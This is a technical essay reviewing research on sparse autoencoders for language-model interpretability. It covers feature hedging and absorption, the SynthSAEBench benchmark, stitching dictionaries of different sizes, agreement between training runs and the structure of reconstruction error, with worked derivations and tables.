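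Interventions can also give the longer description of the circuit some empirical content, which passive data could not. An engineer who replaces the resistor at a fixed temperature changes R without changing T. The law connecting them no longer holds in that experiment, and resistance behaves as a separate factor. The number of factors therefore depends partly on what someone can change separately.

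The theorem's assumptions are demanding, and only some are testable:

- The experiments must include an intervention on every hidden variable. An analyst who doesn't know how many there are cannot confirm this from the data.
- Observed variables must not cause one another, and independence between them must reflect the causal graph and not a coincidental cancellation.
- Any two hidden variables that are causally unconnected must have at least one observed effect each that are unconnected too.
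- No misleading groups may exist. Jiang and Aragam give a stricter condition that guarantees this and that an analyst can check from the distributions.

They tested the method on small simulated graphs, averaging over 100 runs. In graphs where every hidden variable had an observed effect of its own, the recovered graph was off by an average of 0.01 edges with two hidden and five observed variables, and by 2.35 edges with four hidden and eight observed.

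The method would probably fail in a language model because of superposition. If the observed variables are the entries of an activation vector and most features contribute to most entries, nearly every pair of entries is dependent. The graph is then one large clique in every experiment, and the method cannot use separate effects to tell two unconnected features apart.

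## Sparse autoencoders with fewer codes than features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be much wider than its input and still have fewer codes than the input has features. For example, an SAE with 4,096 codes is more than five times as wide as the 768-dimensional activations it takes as input. If those activations contain 16,384 features, at least 12,288 of them cannot have a code of their own.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that a trained SAE with too few codes mixes the missing features into the codes they are correlated with, an effect they call feature hedging. The hand-written encoders of Joshi and colleagues instead drop the surplus features.

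### One code for two features

Their simplest example has two features with perpendicular directions a_1 and a_2, both of length 1, and an SAE with a single code. Feature 1 is active on 25 percent of inputs, and feature 2 is active on 20 percent of those inputs and no others. For example, "dog" might be active only when "animal" is. Both features have strength 1 when active. The input x is therefore a_1 with probability 0.2, a_1 + a_2 with probability 0.05, and zero otherwise.

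Suppose the encoder and decoder share one direction of length 1,

w = cos θ a_1 + sin θ a_2,

so that the code is w·x and the reconstruction is (w·x)w. At θ = 0 the code tracks feature 1 and ignores feature 2, which is what we would want from an SAE with only one code. The squared error is sin²θ when feature 1 is active alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both are active, so the average error is

E(θ) = 0.2 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ).

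Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.2 sin 2θ = 0.1 cos 2θ, or

tan 2θ = 0.5.

The best angle is 13.3 degrees. Since tan 13.3° = 0.24, the code's component along feature 2 is about 0.24 times its component along feature 1. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights on these data and found a ratio of about ¼ in both. An earlier blog post on the same work, also called *Feature Hedging*, derives a quadratic equation with the same solution. In general, tan 2θ is twice the probability that both features are active divided by the probability that feature 1 is active alone, so the angle is zero only if the features never occur together.

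Mixing lowers the average squared error because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight. At θ = 0, the SAE's squared error is 0 when feature 1 is active alone and 1 when both features are active. At 13.3 degrees, those errors become 0.05 and 0.55, and the average falls from 0.050 to 0.038. The mixing gets worse if the child feature accompanies its parent more often. With probabilities of 0.1 for feature 1 alone and 0.3 for both, the code blends the two features in a ratio of 0.85, which is close to equal.

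Mixing barely affects the usual scores in the original example. The cosine between w and a_1 is cos 13.3° = 0.97, so an MCC that compares directions gives 0.97 over matched pairs. One that correlates the code with the strength of feature 1 gives 0.99. Dividing by the number of features (two) instead of the number of matched pairs (one) lowers the first score to 0.49, but a code with no mixing would get 0.50, so the two codes are hard to distinguish with either denominator.

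Mixing can preserve information that a clean code would lose. A code for feature 1 alone leaves 0.18 bits of uncertainty per input about feature 2. The mixed code equals 0.97 when only feature 1 is active and 1.20 when both are, so anyone who knows these values can identify which features are active. This works only because the strengths are fixed. If feature 1 varied in strength, a value of 1.20 could mean either that feature 2 was present or that feature 1 was unusually strong. Whether or not the strengths are fixed, adding w to a model's activations to strengthen feature 1 also adds some of feature 2.

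### Other kinds of correlation

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso kept feature 1 active on 25 percent of inputs and varied how often feature 2 accompanied it.

| Relation | Feature 2 active when feature 1 is | Feature 2 active when feature 1 is not | Feature 2 in the code | Does a stronger sparsity penalty remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | none | nothing to remove |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | positive | no |
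| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | positive | yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | negative | no |

The independent case looks clean in the code, but the decoder's constant vector picked up feature 2 with a strength of 0.2, exactly its average. That constant also explains why the sign of the mixing follows the sign of the correlation. Once a decoder can subtract averages, the best direction for a linear code is the first principal component of the data, for which

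tan 2θ = 2 Cov(z_1, z_2) / (Var(z_1) − Var(z_2)),

provided that feature 1 has the larger variance. This gives no mixing for the independent features, a ratio of 0.25 for the hierarchical ones and 0.23 for the positively correlated ones. The blog post likewise reports slightly less mixing under positive correlation than under a hierarchy.

A sparsity penalty helps prevent feature mixing only when the mixing makes a code active more often. Under positive correlation, a code for feature 1 that includes some of feature 2 is also active when feature 2 occurs alone, and a strong enough penalty discourages this. Under a hierarchy, feature 2 never occurs alone, so the penalty doesn't discourage mixing. The penalty also doesn't discourage a negative component of feature 2, because a negative component never activates the code.

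In a control, an SAE with two codes recovered both features perfectly in the two correlated cases, even with the weak penalty. Correlation alone therefore did not cause the mixing, which also required the SAE to have fewer codes than features.

The same thing happens with more features. The blog post describes an SAE with five codes trained on 20 features, five of which were uncorrelated with one another and more common than the rest. The codes mainly tracked those five, but each also contained components of the other 15. The post also describes a remedy called snap loss, which switches partway through training from the squared length of the error to the length itself. In the two-feature example, the average length is 0.050 for the clean direction and 0.083 for the mixed one, so the new loss favours the clean code. Snap loss largely fixed the 20-feature model, but it failed when the correlated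 features were active on 15 percent of inputs instead of 10. It made no clear difference to SAEs trained on a language model.

Activating too few codes per input can have a similar effect to having too few codes in total. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that when an SAE activates fewer codes per input than there are active features, it can reconstruct better by mixing correlated features than by separating them. An evaluator who finds mixed codes therefore needs to vary the number of active codes before concluding that the dictionary is too narrow.

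### Feature absorption

Adding codes removes the cause of hedging but can lead to a different fault, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call feature absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, they trained an SAE with four codes on four features. When the features were independent, it recovered all of them. They then made one feature (the child) active only when another (the parent) was, with the same frequencies as in the hierarchical example above. The parent's code switched off whenever the child was active, and the child's code represented both features.

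The sparsity penalty causes feature absorption. Suppose the parent feature is "starts with S" and the child feature is the word "short". If each feature has its own code, representing "short" takes two codes of strength 1, for a total of 2. If the decoder direction of the "short" code instead points along the sum of the two features, a single code of strength √2 ≈ 1.41 gives the same reconstruction at a lower penalty.

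The example comes from an actual SAE, trained on layer 3 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. One of its roughly 16,000 codes appears to detect words beginning with S, but it stays off for "short", where a code for that word is active instead. The "short" code's direction is about a fifth as aligned with a probe for the letter as the main code's, but the code is about five times as strong on that word, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting the "short" code to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other code. This effect disappeared once the researchers removed the part of the code's direction that lay along the probe.

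To measure how common absorption is, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues take the words whose first letter a linear probe identifies correctly from the activations. They count a word as a case of absorption when all the main codes for its first letter are off and one other code, aligned with the probe, has a much larger effect on the spelling answer than the rest. The absorption rate is the fraction of these correctly identified words that meet this test. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and the rate rose with the SAE's width and sparsity. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it misses cases where several codes share the absorbed feature or the main code is weak rather than off.

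The two faults also affect different scores. The table uses the hierarchical frequencies from the toy models and assumes ideal versions of both solutions. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a code's activations that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences on which the code activates).

| | Hedging, one code | Absorption, two codes |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | squared error with too few codes | sparsity penalty |
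| Relation between features | any correlation | hierarchy |
| Effect of a wider SAE | less hedging | more absorption |
| Cosine of the parent's code with the parent | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| F1 score of that code as a detector of the parent | 1.00 | 0.89 |

A score based on decoder directions misses the absorbed parent, and a score based on when codes are active misses the hedge. Neither fault destroys information in these examples. Under absorption, the parent is active exactly when at least one of the two codes is, so a probe that reads both can recover it perfectly. But a researcher who relies only on the "starts with S" code would miss a fifth of the cases.

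Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first few codes to reconstruct the input on their own. Those codes then form a narrow SAE, and hedging is worst in narrow SAEs. Absorption and hedging push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave the inner levels less weight in the training loss. In a toy model with three equally common child features, an inner weight of 0.25 almost eliminated both faults. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. On Gemma 2 2B, making each level's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger level gave better results than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, including sparse probing.

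### Measuring hedging without the true features

Nobody can compute the angle θ for a language model, because the directions a_1 and a_2 are unknown. However, hedging makes a prediction that researchers can test. If an existing code contains part of a missing feature and the SAE then gets a new code for that feature, the existing code should lose that part. (Stitching, which moves codes from a wider SAE into a narrower one, also looks for what a small dictionary lacks.)

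Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso turn this into a score called hedging degree. They train an SAE with m codes, make a copy with N extra codes, and continue training both on the same text. Let δ_i be the difference between the two SAEs in the decoder direction of original code i, with all directions scaled to length 1. Then

h = (1/m) Σ_i ( ‖P_new δ_i‖ − ‖P_rand δ_i‖ ),

where P_new projects onto the space spanned by the N new directions and P_rand onto the space spanned by N random ones. Subtracting the random projection removes the overlap expected by chance. They use decoder directions because absorption, in their account, changes a parent's encoder when a child gets its own code but leaves the parent's decoder alone.

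They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and checked their findings on Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 codes, and then trained it on another 250 million. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 codes, hedging degree was highest at 4,096 codes and below, and it fell as the SAEs got wider but never reached zero. The layer made little difference to hedging. BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest codes in each batch, appeared to hedge more than SAEs with a penalty on the size of the codes.

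In one case, a single code added to an SAE of width 8,192 learned to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The existing code that lost the most in the new code's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. This matches the prediction of hedging that a general feature loses part of a more specific one.

The score's fall with width is hard to interpret because the score is an average over all m codes. Adding 64 codes enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1 percent. If each new code corrects a fixed number of existing ones, the average falls in proportion to 1/m even if the affected codes were as badly mixed as those in a smaller dictionary. The score also rises with N until N reaches about 250.

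A small positive value is also weak evidence, because random directions may be too easy a baseline to beat. Projecting any given vector onto a random 64-dimensional subspace of Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space keeps about a sixth of its length. Trained directions probably concentrate where the activations vary most, so unrelated trained codes could overlap by more than that. A fairer baseline might use 64 trained directions from elsewhere in the dictionary. Even a perfect version of hedging degree would measure how much the existing codes change when new ones are added, not how many features still lack a code.

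### SynthSAEBench

With synthetic activations, researchers can compare an SAE directly with the features that generated its input. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and recommend training SAEs with 4,096 codes on it. They chose a narrow SAE because, they say, SAEs for language models always have fewer codes than there are true features.

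Each activation is a sum of feature directions multiplied by random strengths, plus a constant vector. About 34 features are active at a time. Feature frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, so a few features are common and most are rare. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A child can be active only if its parent is, and each parent can have at most one active child at a time. Weak random correlations connect features beyond the trees. The directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.15 between a feature and its closest neighbour.

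Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million samples each, with an average of 15 to 45 active codes.

| SAE | How it limits the active codes | Reconstruction | Recovery of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | penalises the size of the codes | poor | poor |
| BatchTopK | keeps the largest codes in a batch | middling | middling |
| JumpReLU | sets codes below a learned threshold to zero | middling | middling |
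| Matryoshka | as BatchTopK, with nested dictionaries | poor | best |
| Matching pursuit | chooses codes one at a time | best | poor |

One of their two measures of recovery is MCC, which averages the cosines between decoder directions and features over only the 4,096 matched pairs, so an SAE can score 1.00 with three-quarters of the features missing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports MCC values from 0.56 to 0.79 for 35 SAEs of these five kinds. Dividing by all 16,384 features instead would give values from 0.14 to 0.20.

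The other measure is the F1 score of each code as a detector of its closest feature. The best SAE, a Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Supervised linear probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so these features can be read linearly from the activations. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, though. Each probe had its own threshold, tuned to maximise its F1 score, while any code above zero counted as active. The SAE's score was also averaged over codes, several of which can match the same feature, whereas the probes' score was averaged over features. A probe trained on the SAE's codes would show whether the SAE has lost the information or only spread it across several codes.

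The matching-pursuit result is a reason not to use reconstruction to judge whether a dictionary is complete. A matching-pursuit SAE finds the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, the other SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. The matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed them better, but its MCC and F1 score fell. It had the lowest reconstruction error and some of the worst features. They conclude that its more flexible encoder exploits accidental overlaps between features.

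The benchmark also gives some evidence that hedging occurs at a larger scale. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction for most of the SAEs and slightly lowered their F1 scores, as expected if the SAEs were mixing features. But the effect on MCC was inconsistent. The SAEs also always had 4,096 codes, so the experiments don't show how much of the shortfall comes from having too few codes.

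A separate test suggests that a shortage of codes only partly explains why SAEs miss features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 codes. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of codes for each input, recovered 99.9 percent of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 features, though it explained about 67 percent of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43 percent of them, and the other three architectures recovered 7 to 9 percent, mostly common ones, while explaining about 71 percent of the variance.

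The features in that test were uncorrelated and non-hierarchical, and there were enough codes for all of them, so hedging and absorption, in the forms described above, don't explain the failure. TopK's success with equally common features shows that recovery was possible in that setting. The test was unusually crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions compared with 34 in 768 for SynthSAEBench, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. In their BatchTopK count, Korznikov and colleagues also treat a cosine above 0.8 as a match, which a code can reach while carrying a second feature at up to 0.75 times the strength of the first.

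### What a synthetic benchmark assumes

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when every feature is a direction is very unlikely to work on a language model, where some features may not be directions. This argument is plausible for the shape of the features but not for every setting of the benchmark. They estimate that features in SynthSAEBench overlap substantially more than trillions of features would in a large modern model, so an SAE could fail on the benchmark because of crowding that would not occur in practice. They also acknowledge that they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy to match a real network.

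Each feature in the benchmark has one direction and one strength, so the benchmark doesn't test features that take two codes to read, such as an angle stored as a sine and a cosine. It also uses a ratio of four features per code. If a language model has a hundred features per code, or fewer features than codes, the five SAEs could rank differently.

The list of features also lacks the redundancy that complicates real lists. Each feature has its own random strength, which cannot be calculated exactly from the other features. If a child is active, its parent must be too, but the parent's exact strength remains unknown. Leaving out any feature therefore loses information, so the benchmark cannot test whether a score can distinguish omissions that lose none.

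## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

For a language model, a larger SAE trained on the same activations as a smaller one can partly substitute for the missing list of features. If the larger SAE has codes for features that the smaller one lacks, adding those codes to the smaller SAE should improve its reconstruction. Leask and colleagues based a test called stitching on this idea. It is meant to distinguish codes that the smaller SAE is missing from codes that repeat what it already has.

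### Stitching one SAE into another

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per code, so an evaluator can add terms from another SAE without retraining either one. If the smaller SAE has codes ẑ_i, directions w_i and constant b, and primes mark the larger one, the stitched reconstruction is

x̂ = αb + (1 − α)b′ + Σ_i ẑ_i w_i + Σ_j ẑ′_j w′_j.

The sums run over whichever codes the evaluator has chosen from each SAE, and α is the share that comes from the smaller one.

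The first step is to insert a single code from the larger SAE. Let r be the error that the smaller SAE leaves on some input, and let c = ẑ′_j w′_j be the new term. If we ignore the tiny change in the constant, the squared error changes by

‖r − c‖² − ‖r‖² = ‖c‖² − 2 r·c.

If the smaller SAE already reconstructs a fraction f of c, adding c changes the squared error by (2f − 1)‖c‖². The error falls if f is below one half. It rises if f is above one half, because the stitched SAE then reconstructs much of c twice. Leask and colleagues call codes that improve the reconstruction "novel latents" and codes that overlap with existing ones "reconstruction latents". This division is coarse, because a code counts as overlapping when the smaller SAE captures 60 percent of it, even though the other 40 percent is missing.

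Testing every combination of codes would take too long, so Leask and colleagues instead compare the decoder direction of each code in the larger SAE with every decoder direction in the smaller one. They call a code novel if its highest cosine similarity is below a threshold. They chose the threshold by plotting cosine similarity against the change in error, and set it at 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

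In the last step, the evaluator links overlapping codes, connecting a code in one SAE to a code in the other whenever their cosine similarity exceeds the threshold. The evaluator then swaps each connected group as a unit, replacing the smaller SAE's codes with the larger SAE's. Adding all the novel codes and swapping all the groups gradually turns the smaller dictionary into the larger one.

Leask and colleagues applied this to eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 codes. In the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 codes, 657 codes (43 percent) had no close counterpart in the 768-code SAE. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest codes in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3. On inputs where this code is active, mean squared error is higher than on other inputs by 0.59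 for the smaller SAE and by 0.29 for the larger one.

Adding all the novel codes lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10 percent, from 2.72 to about 2.45. The larger SAE's error is 2.22, so missing codes explain a little over half of the difference. According to the main text, swapping groups also improves reconstruction on average, but according to an appendix caption, a swap generally increases the error. Both can be true if a few swaps bring large improvements.

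The results show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but a code can count as novel even if the smaller SAE's codes already contain its information. Suppose a network stores current, resistance and voltage along three separate directions, and the smaller SAE has codes only for the first two. Its decoder can only add directions, so it cannot rebuild the voltage component. A voltage code would lower the error and count as novel, although current and resistance already determine voltage (multi-factor redundancy). An evaluator could check for this by training a nonlinear probe to predict the novel code's activation from the smaller SAE's codes. This check also needs no factor list, because the larger SAE supplies the labels.

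### Splitting, composition and meta-SAEs

Many of the overlapping codes are narrower versions of codes in the smaller SAE, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an early example in which one code for base64 text became three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls for a causal test of whether the new codes in such examples play distinct roles in the model.

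Leask and colleagues also found codes in larger SAEs that resembled several codes in the smaller one, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined features. They illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six codes, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can use nine codes, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The nine codes carry the same information as the six, but a sparsity penalty favours them because fewer are active at a time.

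To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 codes. The meta-SAE reconstructs each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, using about four at a time. It decomposed a code for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It decomposed a code for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

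The meta-latents resemble the codes of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with their closest matches from such an SAE, and retraining the encoder, made its reconstructions only slightly worse. This supports the view that larger SAEs partly recombine what smaller ones have already learned. In another test, a language model read descriptions of a code's meta-latents and picked the right code out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. However, the four wrong answers were random codes, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to choose correctly.

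The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so most of what distinguishes Einstein from Planck may be in the unexplained 45 percent. An interpretable decomposition alone does not show that the original code was redundant.

### Where the cosine rule fails

The blue-square example gives a simple test of the cosine shortcut, though the calculation is ours and not from Leask and colleagues' paper. Suppose a code in the larger SAE combines n perpendicular features with equal weights, and the smaller SAE has a perfect code for each of them. If the features have unit directions a_1, …, a_n, the combined direction is (a_1 + … + a_n)/√n, and its cosine with each of them is 1/√n.

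| Parts in the combined code | Highest cosine | Verdict at 0.7 | Verdict at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (blue square) | 0.71 | overlapping | overlapping |
| 3 (large blue square) | 0.58 | novel | overlapping |
| 6 | 0.41 | novel | overlapping |
| 7 | 0.38 | novel | novel |

None of these codes adds anything, because the smaller SAE already reconstructs every part. At the threshold for GPT-2, the two-part code narrowly counts as overlapping, but the three-part code counts as novel. Inserting the code would give the right answer in every row, because any addition to a perfect reconstruction makes it worse. The error therefore comes from the shortcut, not from stitching itself.

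Real features are not exactly perpendicular, which makes the rule easier to satisfy. If the three parts have cosines of 0.24 with one another, the combined code has a cosine of 0.70 with each. But the meta-SAE's average decomposition would fall well short of that, because four equal perpendicular parts that together explain 55 percent of a direction each have a cosine of only 0.37 with it. Some codes that the rule classifies as novel could therefore be combinations.

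Swaps can count a feature twice when the combined code weights its parts unequally. If "blue" has twice the weight of "square", the cosines are 0.89 and 0.45, so the rule links the combined code only to "blue". The swap then removes "blue" but leaves "square" in place, and the stitched SAE represents the shape twice. For the rule to link both perpendicular parts at a threshold of 0.7, their weights must be within about 2 percent of each other. This double counting may be one reason individual swaps often raise the error.

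Conversely, a code that is mostly about something new can be mistaken for an overlapping one, particularly at the lower threshold. A direction with a cosine of 0.7 to an existing code has 51 percent of its squared length outside that code's direction, and at a cosine of 0.4 the figure is 84 percent.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* proves that two TopK SAEs can reconstruct the same one-dimensional signal perfectly while every cosine between their codes stays below any chosen threshold. In one example, the signal lies along v, and u and u′ are perpendicular to v and to each other. The first SAE adds equal amounts of (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, so the u parts cancel. The second does the same with u′. All the cosines between the two dictionaries have magnitude 0.5, so every code would count as novel at a threshold of 0.7.

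Comparing codes by when they are active can give a different answer from comparing their directions, but not always a better one. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the two kinds of similarity can disagree completely even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. For example, two codes can have the same direction but be active on entirely different inputs. Leask and colleagues found that the two measures mostly agreed in their GPT-2 SAEs, with one explaining 87 percent of the variance in the other for cosines above 0.5.

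Suvorikova and colleagues give every code a weight equal to its share of the SAE's total squared activation. They then move the weights of one dictionary onto the other over the smallest total distance, where codes are closer if they are active on the same inputs. This allows one code to correspond to several. In a comparison of two small SAEs, 99 percent of the weight of one code for family words went to a similar code in the other SAE, but this transferred weight made up only 55 percent of the second code's weight. A threshold would record a match or a mismatch and miss the partial overlap. However, the method must assign all the weight, so it gives a code with no counterpart a distant match instead of leaving it unmatched.

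### Many codes for one curved feature

A larger SAE can also use its extra codes on a feature that the smaller one already represents. Some features are curved sets of points rather than single directions. Days of the week, for example, form a circle in GPT-2's activations. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as the SAEs covered the circle with more codes, each active on a shorter arc.

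They model training as a choice of how many codes n_i to give each feature i. If the feature occurs with probability p_i and has loss L_i(n_i) when present, the SAE minimises

Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i), subject to Σ_i n_i = N.

For ordinary one-direction features, a second code brings no benefit, so an SAE with N codes learns the N most common features. Suppose instead that every feature is curved, the i-th most common feature has frequency p_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a feature with n codes falls as n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, the number of features with at least one code grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many codes would cover only about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved and β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million codes learned 3 million features.

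Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. The strongest evidence against it comes from their toy data. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as features with varying strengths do, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more codes after about two per dimension. The researchers also looked for crowded directions in Gemma Scope SAEs and found few codes whose nearest neighbour was extremely close. In one SAE, every code with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to its nearest neighbour had a neighbour that was never active.

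Their estimate of α needs a correction. They measured how fast activation frequencies fall across the codes of two Gemma Scope SAEs, found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, and concluded that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), so α should be between −0.43 and −0.26. That would put the SAEs outside the problematic range if code frequencies reflect feature frequencies, though splitting and absorption could distort the code frequencies.

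Curved features also cause errors in the cosine rule. Six codes, pointing both ways along three perpendicular axes, can reconstruct any point on a sphere. A direction midway between three of them has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so a larger SAE that covered the sphere more finely would appear to have novel codes.

### Agreement between training runs

Stitching can find only features that the larger SAE has learned, so it cannot reveal features that both SAEs miss. Differences between the SAEs are also hard to interpret, because even two SAEs of the same width can differ just from their random starting weights. Researchers have measured how often codes recur when only the random seed for these weights changes.

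| Work | SAE | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, sparsity penalty | codes with a decoder cosine above 0.7 | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK, 16,384 codes | average chance of recurring at cosine 0.7 | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, TopK, 32,768 codes | matched at 0.7 in encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 codes | matched at 0.7 in encoder and decoder | 30% |
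| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, TopK, 16,384 codes | average decoder cosine after matching | 0.80 |

Reported agreement varies partly because the papers measure it differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) counts a code as shared only if its encoder and decoder weights both match it to the same counterpart. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports an average, using training settings chosen to maximise it. Agreement also depends on the SAEs themselves. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell as SAEs became wider or activated more codes at once, and that SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs.

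Any comparison between widths therefore needs a control at the same width. For the GPT-2 SAEs, 6 percent of codes are novel under the cosine rule when the widths are equal, compared with 43 percent between 768 and 1,536 codes, so chance differences in training do not explain most of the novel codes. For the Llama SAEs, about 70 percent of codes lack a counterpart even at equal width, so a similar percentage between two different widths would be little evidence of what the smaller SAE is missing.

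The overlap between SAEs does not give a reliable estimate of how many features exist, because some codes recur almost every time and others hardly ever. The estimate would use the method ecologists use to estimate an animal population from how many animals they catch twice. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of appearing in any Pythia SAE, the total would be about 32,768/0.42 = 78,000. But under that assumption, only 0.58⁸, or about 1 percent, of one SAE's codes would be absent from all of eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35 percent were.

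Some of the codes found only once are interpretable. One that Paulo and Belrose describe responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. This suggests that a single training run misses some interpretable features.

Another explanation is that two runs have learned the same content in different coordinates. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. About half of the codes in a typical SAE recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about a tenth recurred in 5 percent or fewer. More training reduced the unstable group to about 8 percent but no further. They reproduced the effect with 100 synthetic features, 20 of which shared a single plane. The SAEs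 recovered the other 80 almost every time. The directions they found within the plane changed from run to run, and the codes for those directions recurred only about a quarter of the time.

In that synthetic case, every run has learned the plane, so the disagreement is not evidence of missing information. The evidence for GPT-2 is weaker because the unstable codes span an effective 59 to 65 percent of the 768 dimensions, and two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap considerably. Removing unstable codes did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable codes as stable ones, so most of what the unstable codes represent has little effect on average.

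Song and colleagues used synthetic data to check whether runs that agree more with each other also recover the true features better. They measured both with MCC, computed on decoder directions and averaged over matched pairs.

| Codes | True features | MCC with the true features | MCC between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The first SAE has recovered nearly every feature, but its runs disagree because several codes can represent each one. The second lacks codes for at least 720 features but still scores 0.75, because features without codes do not count toward the score. A score of 0.80 on Pythia is far above the 0.15 or so that two random dictionaries of that size would get, but it could occur with either too many or too few codes.

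Agreement is most useful for judging individual codes. In the Pythia SAEs, the average cosine between matched codes rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. Dictionaries are also most likely to lack rare features, so agreement is lowest where an evaluator most needs it. In a control by Gerasimov and colleagues that used a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable codes nearly disappeared, although a language model could still write convincing descriptions of many codes.

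### What the reconstruction error contains

When there is no larger SAE to compare with, an evaluator can examine what the existing one fails to reconstruct. Low error alone is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features, as the matching-pursuit SAEs showed. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram (2026)*, 200 SAEs reached nearly the lowest possible error, but in every setting they matched on average less than 4 percent of the 256 synthetic features.

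The structure of the error may be more informative than its size. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used a linear map to predict the error vector, x − x̂, from the activation x. For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance. If the error were random noise, the map would have explained almost none. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

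Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the error linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, widening the SAE while keeping the number of active codes fixed reduced the linear part but left the nonlinear part roughly constant. They infer that the additional features wider SAEs learn come from the linear part, and that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features. If this trend continues, further widening would not remove the nonlinear part. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best codes reduced the total error by only 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

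Their more direct tests showed a smaller difference between the two parts. SAEs trained separately on each part left 54 percent of the linear error and 59 percent of the nonlinear error unexplained, and the codes from the linear part were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. If one part consisted mostly of missing features and the other had hardly any, we would expect a larger gap.

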